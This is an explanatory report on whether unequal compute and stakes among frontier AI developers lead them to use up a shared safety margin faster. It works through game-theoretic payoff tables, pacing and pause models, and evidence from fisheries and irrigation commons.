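# How unequal capability among AI developers affects shared safety investment over time

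## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Frontier AI developers are the companies and states that build the most capable AI systems. They compete for customers and the technical lead, but a bad enough failure of one developer's system could ruin all of them and many other people. The developers' shared safety margin is the gap between the capability of the best existing system and the highest level of capability that safety researchers and public institutions can cope with. A developer uses up some of this margin when it pushes the best system further, while holding back gives safety work time to widen it. The question is whether rivals of unequal strength use up the margin faster than evenly matched ones when nobody can fully enforce an agreement to hold back.

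The question became practical in 2026. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning that developers should slow the growth of capability so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, identify the obstacle to slowing down, which is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it does. Later in September six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House on safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI.

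### Two labs and one disaster

Suppose two labs lead the field. Lab A has three times the computing power of Lab B, and a disaster at either would put both out of business. Which lab has more reason to hold back? If it did, would the other follow, or would it use the time to gain ground?

A ratio of three to one is realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American labs in December 2025, including about 1.74 million "H100-equivalents" for OpenAI and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. This unit converts a mixed fleet of chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, so a chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 counts as 2.3 (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that the true ratio could be nearer two or nearer four. Such gaps also change over time. Josh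 You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) compares Anthropic's fourfold yearly growth with threefold growth at OpenAI. At those rates, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would rise by a third every year.

One intuition is that Lab A will be the more careful lab. Its lead lets it spend three extra months on testing and still release first, and its larger business gives it more to lose. On this view, the dangerous situation is a close race, because neither lab can take even an extra week to test without risking falling behind.

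The opposite intuition starts with Lab B, which cannot expect to win by being as careful as a rival with three times its resources, so it may drop some of the tests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states this worry in its title. The pessimistic view can also apply to Lab A. When rivals show restraint, each usually slows down because the other does. If Lab B has no prospect of catching up, it has nothing to offer Lab A in return for slowing down.

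These intuitions can all hold for the same pair of labs, so intuition alone does not settle the question. Lab A might have time to spare but see no reason to use it for safety. Lab B might do little harm, even if it is reckless, while its systems remain far behind the best. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader either waits for its rival or races on, depending on the conditions.

### Compute, capability and safety investment

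Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab uses. Gan separates three uses for it: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. All three draw on the same chips, so a lab that gives more to one must take it from another. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly, with half for serving users and half for research and training. That estimate does not include a separate figure for safety research. Gan's baseline scenario assumes that 5 percent of all compute goes to safety research and 50 percent to capability research.

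Capability is what a system can do. It depends on ideas, data and staff as well as compute, and a lab with three times the compute need not progress three times as fast. Gan assumes that a lab must quadruple its research compute to double its pace, which would make Lab A about 1.7 times as fast as Lab B if the two started level and devoted the same share to research. Economic models usually reduce capability to a single number to define a leader, a follower and the gap between them, but this hides the fact that real systems are better at some things than others.

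Safety investment is everything a developer gives up to make its systems safer. It includes money for safety staff and the compute they use, as well as time, such as weeks spent testing before a release or a decision to postpone the next model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the broader term "responsible development", which also covers a system's social effects and includes a willingness to abandon projects that fail to meet a high standard of safety. Time is often a bigger sacrifice than money, because a leading lab that delays can lose customers, scarce staff and data to a competitor that releases first. These losses do not appear in a safety budget.

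Delaying capability research improves safety only if someone uses the time to work on safety. In Gan's account, safety research continues during the pause, so the lab knows more when it reaches each later level of capability. But the lab also spends longer at its present level, and the extra time adds risk if the systems already running are dangerous. The usual measure of this risk is the hazard, the rate at which a disaster happens given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of disaster over a year.

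### Costs and benefits that fall on others

An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision brings to people who had no part in it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as its buyer. The maker loses sales if its buyers are unhappy, but pedestrians are not its customers, so it will spend too little on preventing their injuries unless the law makes it pay for them.

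The same thing happens among AI developers. Suppose that Lab A is worth $75 billion and Lab B $25 billion. A decision that adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costs the two of them $1 billion in expectation. Lab A counts $750 million of this as its own loss, and Lab B counts only $250 million. The share that a developer counts is its stake, and Gan calls the share it neglects the "hazard externality". Lab A's larger stake seems to give it more reason to take care, but Lab A may also gain more from speed than Lab B does, and this arithmetic leaves out such gains.

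This gives a standard for judging whether developers are going too fast. They over-use the margin if they consume it faster than they would if they decided jointly and counted every developer's losses. The standard is lenient because it leaves out everyone who is not a developer, and the public might well want a slower pace than the developers would jointly choose.

Economists classify shared resources by whether people can be kept from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A common-pool resource is hard to keep people from using, and use depletes it. A fishery is the standard example, because boats are hard to keep away and every fish caught leaves fewer in the sea. A public good is also hard to keep people from using, but use does not deplete it. For example, any number of labs can use a published method for detecting deception in a model at the same time. People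 tend to take too much from a common pool and contribute too little to a public good, so it matters which of the two a shared safety margin resembles.

### Equilibrium and discounting

Game theory deals with decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Take two labs of equal size that split a market worth 100. Each can hold back or race. A lab that races alone takes 20 from the other, and if both race, neither gains on its rival. Any racing, whether by one lab or both, brings a 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Multiplying each lab's business by its chance of surviving gives these payoffs, with Lab 1's first:

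| | Lab 2 holds back | Lab 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 holds back** | 50, 50 | 24, 56 |
| **Lab 1 races** | 56, 24 | 40, 40 |

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If both labs show restraint, either could raise its payoff from 50 to 56 by racing. If both race, a lab that stopped alone would fall from 40 to 24, so mutual racing is the equilibrium. The labs therefore end up with 40 each when they could have had 50 each, which is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Labs can reach this outcome without calculating anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams that each cut safety a little, then a little more, in response to the others' cuts.

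A game can have more than one equilibrium. If the chance of disaster is 40 percent instead of 20, a lab that races alone gets 42, the lab it leaves behind gets 18, and two racing labs get 30 each. Mutual restraint, which gives each lab 50, is now an equilibrium because a lab that broke it would get only 42. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium because a lab that held back alone would drop from 30 to 18. The labs' choices therefore depend on what they expect of each other. Askell and colleagues say a company should cooperate when doing so has the higher expected value, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. With these numbers, a lab should hold back only if it puts that likelihood above 60 percent. In the original table, it should race however likely it thinks the other is to cooperate.

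Askell and colleagues use this rule to identify five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the payoffs a lab faces: more to gain from mutual restraint, less to lose from restraint that the rival does not return, less to gain from exploiting a rival's restraint, and a worse outcome when no lab shows restraint. Both labs in the table are the same size, so the example shows how an equilibrium works but not the effect of inequality.

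Actual developers make such choices month after month, so the analysis needs discounting, which means counting a later gain or loss as less than the same amount today. Gan uses a rate of 0.25 percent a month, at which $100 ten years away is worth about $74 now, compared with about $16 at 20 percent a year. A developer with the higher rate has less reason to give up this year's profits to avoid a disaster in the next decade. It also has less to fear from a rival's threat to retaliate later, and such threats are one of the few things that can sustain an agreement when no authority enforces it.

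### Competition, the number of competitors, and inequality

People discussing AI races often confuse three questions: whether competition lowers safety, whether more competitors lower it further, and whether inequality among a fixed number of competitors lowers it.

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote, give the general argument about competition itself. A company certain of being first would invest in safety up to the level that customers, courts and regulators reward. When several companies work on similar systems, and first place is worth more than second and second more than third, speed becomes more valuable. Each company then gives up more by putting money or staff into safety instead of speed. When one company cuts safety to move faster, the others' expected places fall, which gives them a reason to cut too. The companies may finish in much the same order as if they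 had all been careful, but with more dangerous systems.

Askell and colleagues say the argument holds only if being first brings a real advantage and outside pressure is weak. In many markets, late entrants do better because they learn from the pioneer's mistakes. Drug companies also value speed, but they do not race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation and liability make them bear more of the cost of failures. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that competition can slow firms down as well as speed them up, since they may wait for a rival to do the risky experimenting.

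The number of competitors is a separate question from how unequal they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens when more firms divide a fixed pool of industry resources. According to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the paper finds that a larger share of those resources goes to speed. This result compares, for example, two firms with five, and does not tell us whether two equal firms are safer than two unequal ones.

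The number of developers and the inequality between them tend to change together. If SpaceXAI had closed at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's five labs would have become four, and the ratio between the largest and the smallest would have dropped from about 2.8 to 1.75. If the remaining labs had then taken more care, an observer could not have told whether the cause was having fewer labs or less inequality. A fair test of inequality keeps the number of labs and their total compute fixed and changes only how the compute is divided, for instance by comparing two labs that have two million chips each with two that have three million and one million. Armstrong and colleagues treat the number of teams separately from the gap between the top two.

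The rest of this report considers only inequality among a fixed number of developers. To judge its effect, we need to establish what the developers share and how they are unequal, then work out what models of a single race and of a continuing race predict. We then need to allow for rivals who learn of each other's progress late and cannot reliably punish a broken promise. We can check the predictions against experiments and the conduct of actual companies, and use the results to compare arrangements that might protect the safety margin.

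## Identify what the developers share and how it is used up

Whether the shared safety margin behaves like a fishery or like a published method depends on what the developers share, which four quantities help to define. The capability frontier, A, is the level of the best existing system. The safety threshold, X, is the highest level that researchers and institutions can cope with, and the margin runs from A up to X. The capability gap, G, is the leader's capability minus the follower's. The distance above safety, D, is A minus X, so it is negative while some margin remains and positive once the frontier has passed the threshold.

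Suppose the leader is at 10, the follower at 6 and the threshold at 8. Then A is 10, G is 4 and D is 2, so the developers have used up the whole margin and passed the threshold by 2. If the leader had stopped at 7, the developers would still have a margin of 1.

The letters come from Fudenberg and Koh, whose game has two firms and a threshold that rises at a constant speed, more slowly than a firm can develop. If a racing leader gains one unit a year and the threshold rises half a unit, each year of racing uses up half a unit of margin, each year of pausing restores half a unit, and pacing keeps the margin constant. The firms cannot change the threshold's speed, which keeps the game simple but leaves out their own safety research.

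### What raises the threshold

An earlier version of the idea treats each developer separately. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) describes a developer by its "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and its "safety range", the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider a developer safe only while its safety range is above its capability frontier. Two labs with equally capable systems can have different safety ranges if one has better safeguards. Fudenberg and Koh get a single shared margin by assuming that all developers face the same threshold and comparing it with only the most capable system.

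In Carlsmith's account, several kinds of progress extend the safety range, including better control over an AI system's motivations and tighter limits on what a misbehaving system can do. Some of this work happens outside the labs, for example when institutions make the wider world harder for such a system to attack. Carlsmith compares a developer to an expedition in a dark cave, where slime gives off poison gas if anything touches it. Safety research is like a heat lamp that can melt the slime safely, and the ability to judge risk is like the weak flashlight the explorers must use to find it. Because that ability is weak, nobody knows X exactly, and Carlsmith allows that someone who thinks AI is safe by default might set no limit at all.

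Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing raises A and also leaves less time for safety work. If capability grows twice as fast, researchers can use each generation of systems for half as long before the next one replaces it, so they have done less safety work by the time systems reach any given level of capability. Legislation and public debate cannot speed up to match. Racing developers also have more reason to keep their research secret, which deprives that debate of information.

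The same paper also presents the opposing view that safety researchers may need advanced systems to study, and that those systems may do some of the research, so holding back A also holds back X. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes some truth in both positions. In his scenarios, safety research makes moderate progress until the decisive kind of system exists, then very rapid progress for weeks or months once researchers can test that system. Progress stays fast for about another year, returns to its earlier pace for several years, and finally becomes very slow. Bostrom chose this schedule because it seemed plausible, and did not base it on data. If it is roughly right, a pause at that stage restores far more margin in its first year than in its tenth, and a threshold that rises at constant speed is a reasonable approximation only over short periods.

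### Three things the developers might share

The technical margin, X minus A, is one candidate for the shared stock. Two others are the safety knowledge the developers publish and their mutual restraint, meaning each one's willingness to hold back because it trusts the others to do the same.

| | Does one developer's use leave less for others? | Can others keep a developer out? | Does it regrow? |
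|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical margin** | Yes, if the use moves the frontier | No, unless they can block its access to chips or other inputs | Yes, as X rises |
| **Published safety knowledge** | No | Only before publication | It accumulates, but parts go out of date |
| **Mutual restraint** | Yes | Only in part | Only if trust returns |

If the threshold is at 8 and the leader moves from 5 to 7, the technical margin shrinks from 3 to 1 for every developer, including those that gained nothing from the move. A follower that moves from 3 to 5 in the meantime uses up none of the margin.

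When research findings are published, each lab may wait for the others to fund the work. Using the knowledge does not deplete it, but it can become less useful as frontier AI systems advance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that researchers expect most current alignment techniques, the methods for making AI systems act as intended, to work only up to some level of capability.

A developer uses up mutual restraint by racing while the others hold back. It gains ground at their expense, which gives them less reason to hold back next time. They can retaliate by racing too, but as long as they remain careful, they cannot stop the racing developer from benefiting from the lower risk. Whether restraint recovers depends on how the others respond. In one arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh examine, both firms race forever after either one departs from the agreed pace.

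Restraint can disappear while the technical margin is unchanged. Suppose the threshold is at 8, the leader is at 5, and the follower secretly moves from 2 to 4 in breach of a promise. The margin is still 3, but the leader now has a reason to stop pacing, and the margin will shrink if it does. Safety research cannot repair this damage, because a higher X does not make a rival's promises more believable.

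### How separate decisions add up to one risk

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) noted that theorists usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of individual contributions. He also described a weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution determines the amount, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under his best-shot rule, the largest contribution determines the amount, as when a community needs only one person to win a prize on which everything depends.

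Hirshleifer found that people undersupply the good much less under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, and more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, someone who contributes too little reduces the supply for everyone, and others cannot make up for it, whereas under the best-shot rule everyone can hope that somebody else will succeed. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported the theory.

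For AI developers, the corresponding question is how systems of different capability combine into one hazard. One possibility is that the risk depends only on the most capable system. If the leader is again at 10 and the threshold at 8, the risk stays the same when the follower rises from 6 to 9, because the leader is still 2 above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh make this assumption, which fits a disaster that only the most capable system could cause.

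Alternatively, every developer's excess may count. The follower was below the threshold and is now one unit above it, so the summed excess rises from 2 to 3. If each unit of excess adds a hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of a disaster within a year rises from about 22 percent to about 31 percent. Adding up the excess makes sense when any system above the threshold could cause the disaster on its own, for instance by helping someone build a weapon.

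The shared danger may also depend on the least careful developer, meaning the one whose capability most exceeds its safety range. This rule requires a separate safety range for each developer, as in Carlsmith. If the leader is at 10 with a safety range of 11, and the follower is at 9 with a safety range of 6, the leader is safe and the follower is three units beyond what it can handle, so the danger comes from the follower. This rule gives a different answer from looking at the frontier alone only when developers are unequal in safety skill or care, because if they all had the same safety range, the leader would always have the largest excess.

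With a common threshold, restraint is a weakest-link good, because the shared margin is the smallest of the developers' individual margins. Hirshleifer used the weakest-link rule to explain why people are often so unselfish in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their part. His result is only partly encouraging for AI developers, because a person who neglects their part in a disaster only saves some effort, while a developer that races can also take its rivals' customers, and it may value them more than the safety it gives up. Safety research is closer to a best-shot good whenever one lab's breakthrough would serve everyone, and Hirshleifer's result predicts a more serious shortfall in that case.

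The rule also affects how unequal capability changes the margin at a given moment. If the two developers' total capability is 16 and the threshold is 8, an equal division puts both exactly at the threshold, whereas a division into 10 and 6 puts the leader two units above it. Inequality is therefore worse under either rule, whether it uses the frontier's excess or the summed excess. With a total of 20, the rules give different results. Moving from 10 and 10 to 12 and 8 raises the frontier's excess from 2 to 4, but the sum stays at 4. These comparisons take capabilities as given, so they do not show whether unequal developers would choose to advance faster.

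### What a pause does to the risk

A pause stops A from rising, but its effect on the chance of disaster depends on the source of the danger. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent in it. The standard example is an asteroid strike, which is more likely in the next twenty years than in the next ten. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving to a new situation. The EA Forum article *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. With AI, a system that criminals could misuse on any day creates a state risk, while a training run that might produce a system its makers can't control creates a step risk.

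Fudenberg and Koh model a state risk. The hazard is zero until the frontier passes the threshold X, may jump at that point, and does not fall as the excess D grows. It continues during a pause because the dangerous system still exists. With the leader at 10 and X at 8 and rising by half a unit a year, the frontier would have to stay still for four years before it was safe. At a hazard of 1 percent a month for each unit of excess, the chance of a disaster in that time is about 38 percent. If the leader raced instead, D would grow from 2 to 4 and the chance would be about 76 percent. The pause is well worth having, but pausing before the frontier crossed the threshold would have avoided this risk entirely.

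State risk can also be a reason to go faster. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a hazard that depends only on the level of technology. The total risk is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at every level, and so halves the total risk. Stopping forever at a level with any hazard makes a catastrophe eventually certain.

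This argument requires protective technologies to speed up along with dangerous ones, and the paper includes a case in which they do not. In that case, safety improves as time passes, however fast technology advances, and a large enough acceleration reduces the chance of long-term survival from above zero to zero. The developers' shared margin resembles this case if X depends mainly on the time that researchers and legislators need, and is closer to the original case if X depends mainly on having advanced systems to study. People who disagree about pauses therefore disagree largely about what raises the threshold. Neither case supports a permanent halt above the threshold unless X keeps rising, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of the paper, conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive.

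For step risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a series of experiments that each carry a fixed chance of catastrophe. Running them earlier or later doesn't change the total chance, which falls only if some are cancelled. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that other dangers accumulate while developers wait for safety work to make a step less dangerous. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with the rule that the best time to take a step is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard. For example, it is better to wait if another month of work would raise the chance of a safe step from 90 to 91 percent, an improvement of about 1.1 percent, and other dangers carry a risk of 0.5 percent a month.

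Step risk also makes it less plausible that only the frontier matters. If every training run at level 10 could go wrong, a follower that repeats the leader's step takes the same risk again, even though A does not move.

### Where the comparison with a fishery fails

One can object that safety is not a common-pool resource, because developers do not divide the margin between them as boats divide a catch. If only the frontier matters, a follower that builds a system at level 7 after the leader has done so uses up nothing further. The developers share exposure to a disaster. Economists call this a public bad because everyone faces the whole of it and one developer's exposure does not reduce another's.

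The objection is correct, and it makes the situation look worse in one respect. Scarce fish are harder to catch, which slows the boats down, but a shrinking safety margin does not make the next AI system any harder to build.

The comparison with a fishery is still close enough to explain over-use. The room below the threshold is limited and refills at a limited speed, and any developer with enough resources can use it. A developer that advances the frontier considers only its own stake in the added risk. However, fishery results that depend on one boat's catch reducing another's need further argument before they can be applied to AI developers.

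Safety knowledge fits the fishery comparison even less well, because using it does not deplete it. Treating it as if it were depleted would lead labs to ration methods that they could share at no loss to safety. Someone who mistook knowledge for the shared stock might also expect better research to be enough, however fast frontier capabilities advanced. Even free copying has a possible drawback, because a developer may go ahead with something it would otherwise have avoided once a technique lowers the danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises this concern about selfish actors, who may accept larger gambles than would be good for humanity.

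Confusing restraint with the technical margin leads to two errors. A regulator who watched only X minus A would miss a follower's broken promise until the leader responded by speeding up. A regulator who assumed that every advance reduces the margin would hold the follower at 6 to prevent a risk that comes entirely from the leader at 10, if only the frontier matters. But if every developer's excess counts, letting the follower rise to 9 would increase the total excess by half.

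## Identify what is unequal, using the theory of fisheries and other commons

Economists have long asked whether unequal users take worse care of a shared fishery, forest or canal than equal ones. Their answers conflict, partly because users can be unequal in several ways, four of which matter for AI developers.

| Inequality | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Stake** | How much of the loss from a disaster each developer bears | Lab A bears three-quarters of the loss |
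| **Capacity** | How fast a developer can use up the margin | Lab A has three times Lab B's compute |
| **Position** | Who leads, and by how much | Lab A is at 10 and Lab B at 6 |
| **Patience** | How much weight a developer gives to later gains and losses | Lab A discounts the future at 5 percent a year, Lab B at 25 percent |

Lab A is ahead on all four counts, but a real developer may be ahead on some and behind on others. A government that enters the race late may have more chips than the leader and still be behind it. A company with the best system may have impatient investors.

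### The case for a dominant member

The economist Mancur Olson made the best-known argument that inequality can help a group provide a collective good in 1965. In a small group of unequal members, the largest may receive so much of the benefit that it will provide the good even if it must pay the whole cost. Suppose a programme of safety research costs $2 billion and would spare two labs an expected loss of $3 billion. If each lab has half the stake, each would save $1.5 billion, and neither would pay for the programme alone. A lab with three-quarters of the stake would save $2.25 billion, so it would fund the programme, and its rival would benefit without paying. Olson called this the "'exploitation' of the great by the small".

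His argument holds only under particular conditions. In *Unequal Irrigators*, Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson describe a village in Ceylon where each farmer had to clean the stretch of canal that crossed his own land. A large landowner had the most canal to clean and also the most to gain from clean canals, so he might do his part even if nobody else did. Inequality can also help when a project, such as a dam, needs a large outlay before it yields anything, because only a rich member can afford to begin. But *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons, Part I* (Baland and Platteau, 1997) concludes that without regulation the overall effect of unequal wealth is ambiguous.

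Olson's argument is also difficult to apply to AI because restraint is a weakest-link good. *Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons* (Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan, 1996) treats restraint in using a resource as equivalent to contributing to a public good, and for one user's incentives it is. But while a large lab can fund research for both itself and its rival, it cannot hold back on the rival's behalf. Olson's argument therefore gives more reason to expect safety research from a dominant lab than to expect the margin to survive.

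### A worked example with unequal stakes

A small calculation, which uses no data about actual labs, illustrates how the distribution of stakes can matter. Each of two labs chooses how much to draw from the shared margin. A lab that draws *x* gains ln(*x*), the natural logarithm of *x*, so each doubling of its draw is worth the same amount. Each unit that either lab draws adds *h* to their combined expected loss. A lab with stake *v* counts only the share *v* of that loss, and the two stakes add up to 1.

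A lab that draws slightly more gains an extra 1/*x* per unit and loses an extra *vh*. The lab stops where the two are equal, at *x* = 1/(*vh*). If the labs chose jointly, they would count the whole loss *h*, and each would draw 1/*h*. The table also includes a case in which Lab B lacks the compute to draw more than 1/*h*.

| Stakes of A and B | Lab A draws | Lab B draws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
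| Joint choice | 1/*h* | 1/*h* | 2/*h* |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2/*h* | 2/*h* | 4/*h* |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.25/*h* | 5/*h* | 6.25/*h* |
| 0.5 and 0.5, B capped | 2/*h* | 1/*h* | 3/*h* |
| 0.8 and 0.2, B capped | 1.25/*h* | 1/*h* | 2.25/*h* |

Without a cap, two equal labs draw twice the amount they would jointly choose, and the unequal pair draws more than three times that amount. Compared with a lab in the equal pair, Lab A draws 0.75/*h* less because its stake is larger, but Lab B draws 3/*h* more because its stake is smaller. In general, the total is 1/(*hv*(1 − *v*)), which is lowest when the stakes are equal.

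The cap reverses the effect of unequal stakes. With Lab B held to 1/*h*, moving from equal to unequal stakes lowers the total from 3/*h* to 2.25/*h*, because Lab A becomes more careful and the cap stops Lab B from drawing more in response to its smaller stake. Unequal stakes are therefore harmful if the lab with little to lose has the capacity to do damage, and helpful otherwise. If the cap applied to Lab A instead, the two labs with unequal stakes would still draw 6/*h*.

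These results depend on how much a lab gains from each additional unit it draws. Suppose that gain falls in a straight line, from 10 for the first unit to zero for the tenth, and *h* is 4. Two labs with equal stakes each draw 8. With stakes of 0.8 and 0.2, they draw 6.8 and 9.2. The total is 16 in both cases, so inequality has no effect on it.

A second change matters more for real developers, since a lab with more to lose may also have more to gain. If Lab A gains 1.6 ln(*x*) and Lab B gains 0.4 ln(*x*), in proportion to their stakes of 0.8 and 0.2, each draws 2/*h*, as two equal labs would. The total in the table rose because what each lab stood to lose was out of proportion to what it stood to gain.

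The calculation also adds the two draws together. If only the frontier mattered, the loss would depend on the larger draw alone. Two labs with equal stakes could then both stop at 2/*h*, which is what they would choose jointly. A lab that went further alone would lose more than it gained, and one that stopped earlier would give up gains without reducing the loss. With stakes of 0.8 and 0.2, the less concerned Lab B would go on to 5/*h*, and Lab A would follow because catching up would add nothing to the danger.

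### When size brings both capacity and a stake

Stake and capacity were separate in the worked example, but in many real commons they increase together, because a fisher with more boats can do more damage and will also catch more of the remaining fish. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan modeled this case with two fishers and two periods.

Each of two fishers has a fixed number of boats, and each boat catches one fish per period while the fish last. Fish left after the first period multiply by a factor *G*. In the second period, both fishers send out all their boats and divide the catch in proportion to the boats they own. The best plan for the two together is to catch nothing in the first period.

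Each fish left in the water becomes *G* fish, but a fisher gets only his share of them. Waiting is worthwhile if his share times *G* is at least 1, provided the other fisher waits too. If the stock triples, a fisher needs at least a third of the boats for waiting to be worthwhile. The next table applies the model to an initial stock of 100 fish, a growth factor of 3 and 300 boats.

| Boats | Who waits | Total catch |
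|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | Both, if each expects the other to | 300 |
| 210 and 90 | Neither | 100 |
| 240 and 60 | Only the larger | 180 |
| 270 and 30 | Only the larger | 240 |
| 300 and 0 | The sole owner | 300 |

If the smaller fisher has 90 boats, he would get only 30 percent of the later catch, so he takes 90 fish at once. That would leave only ten fish for the larger fisher to protect, so he rushes too. If the smaller fisher has 60 boats, he still rushes, but 40 fish survive and become 120. The larger fisher gets 96 of them by waiting, compared with 80 if he had also rushed. The total catch therefore falls and later recovers as inequality rises, a relationship Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan describe as U-shaped.

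In this model, the worst partner is a mid-sized one, which has enough boats to ruin the fishery but too small a share to want to save it. If AI developers resemble these fishers, the most worrying follower is close enough to the leader to use up most of the margin but expects little of the later profit. A tiny follower would be just as reckless but do less harm.

Whether a particular ratio is dangerous depends on how much the stock would grow. Two fishers with boats in a ratio of three to one would empty the fishery if the stock tripled, but both could wait if it quadrupled, because the smaller one's quarter share would then be just enough to justify waiting. The number of users also matters. Equal fishers will wait only if the growth factor is at least as large as their number, so five of them would need the stock to grow at least fivefold.

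In this model, equality makes restraint possible but not certain. If two fishers have 150 boats each and each expects the other to rush, both rush, and each catches 50 fish instead of 150.

The larger fisher can sometimes persuade the smaller one to hold back by giving him boats. If the owner of 210 boats gave him ten, both fishers would have a large enough share to wait, and the larger fisher's catch would rise from 70 to 200. The gift works because it gives the smaller fisher a larger stake in the future stock. If the extra boats came without a claim on the later catch, they would only let him take more at once.

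Who conserves also depends on outside opportunities. In Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan's model, each fisher can catch as much as he is able to in the first period and then move his boats elsewhere. The poorer fisher leaves if outside earnings rise with wealth but level off, while the richer one can be the one to leave if they rise at an increasing rate. There are field examples of both. In Mali and Mauritania, absentee owners of large herds took less interest in preventing overgrazing than small herders did. In the Senegalese Sahel, refugees, who were more likely than other peasants to be landless, overcut trees for charcoal.

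The counterpart in AI would be a company with another large business. If an accident led governments to shut down the AI industry, such a company would lose a smaller share of its value than a company that only developed AI. Its other business would not protect it from a disaster that ruined everyone.

### Agreeing on a limit

Unequal users may also find it harder to agree on a rule. In the Texas shrimp fishery, which Johnson and Libecap studied in 1982, boats were catching less and less because of overfishing. Quotas based on each boat's ability would have been too hard to administer, so the only practical limit was the same quota for everyone. The most productive fishers would have given up the most under such a quota and could have ended up worse off than with no limit.

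A cap of one million chips on every AI developer would have a similar effect. A lab with three million would lose two-thirds of its compute, while a lab with one million would lose nothing.

Baland and Platteau (1998) generalise the problem in *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons, Part II*. When regulators have only blunt instruments, inequality magnifies the difference between a rule's effects on one user and on another. If every user must gain, the total improvement a rule can achieve therefore shrinks as inequality grows. Their later article, *The Ambiguous Impact of Inequality on Local Resource Management*, distinguishes this case from voluntary provision. Inequality may help or harm when users contribute by choice, but it tends to make regulation less acceptable.

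In a 1990 study, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for conditions that long-lasting commons shared. One was a rough proportion between what each user contributes and what each receives. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson observe that such a rule should neutralise the effects of inequality, good or bad. In the worked example, too, unequal stakes made no difference once gains were proportional to them.

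Ostrom's other conditions were clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules that fit local circumstances, a say for users in changing the rules, monitoring, penalties that start small, cheap ways to settle disputes, freedom from interference by higher authorities and, for large systems, several layers of organisation. Her list does not include equality. Her work helps to explain why commons often survive when models of selfish users predict their ruin. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2025) responds to this discrepancy by modelling fisheries with a mixture of selfish and cooperative behaviour.

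### Evidence from canals and forests

Irrigation provides the best field data, because researchers have compared dozens of systems at once. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson review these surveys, and most of the results link inequality to worse outcomes.

Tang compiled case studies of irrigation systems, 27 of which included information on income differences. Users followed the rules and maintained the canals well in 89 percent of the systems with low income inequality, 75 percent of those with moderate inequality and 17 percent of those with high inequality. Tang advised caution because many of his other cases lacked this information. In Lam's data on 127 systems in Nepal, high income inequality was associated with poorer water delivery and lower productivity, but not with worse physical condition. Bardhan surveyed 48 irrigation units in south India and found that canals were less well maintained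 where landholdings were more unequal.

Some studies found the U shape. Khwaja examined 123 infrastructure projects in northern Pakistan, including irrigation and roads. Maintenance got worse as landholding became less equal, then improved at high levels of inequality. In the Indian villages, conflicts over water were most likely at moderate levels of inequality.

In Dayton-Johnson's study of 54 Mexican irrigation systems, inequality had a positive direct association with maintenance, as Olson would predict. But unequal communities more often allocated water in proportion to land, a rule that suited large landowners, and systems with that rule were less well maintained. This indirect effect outweighed the direct one, so inequality was harmful to maintenance overall.

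Position matters on a canal because farmers near the source get water before those at the far end. In Nepal, irrigation systems with modern headworks, the structures that divert water from the river, performed worse on all of Lam's measures. Lam's explanation is that the new structures gave more bargaining power to farmers near the source, who no longer needed as much help from the others. In the Philippines, too, systems in which farmers at the far end had been short of water performed worse after the government handed the systems over to their users.

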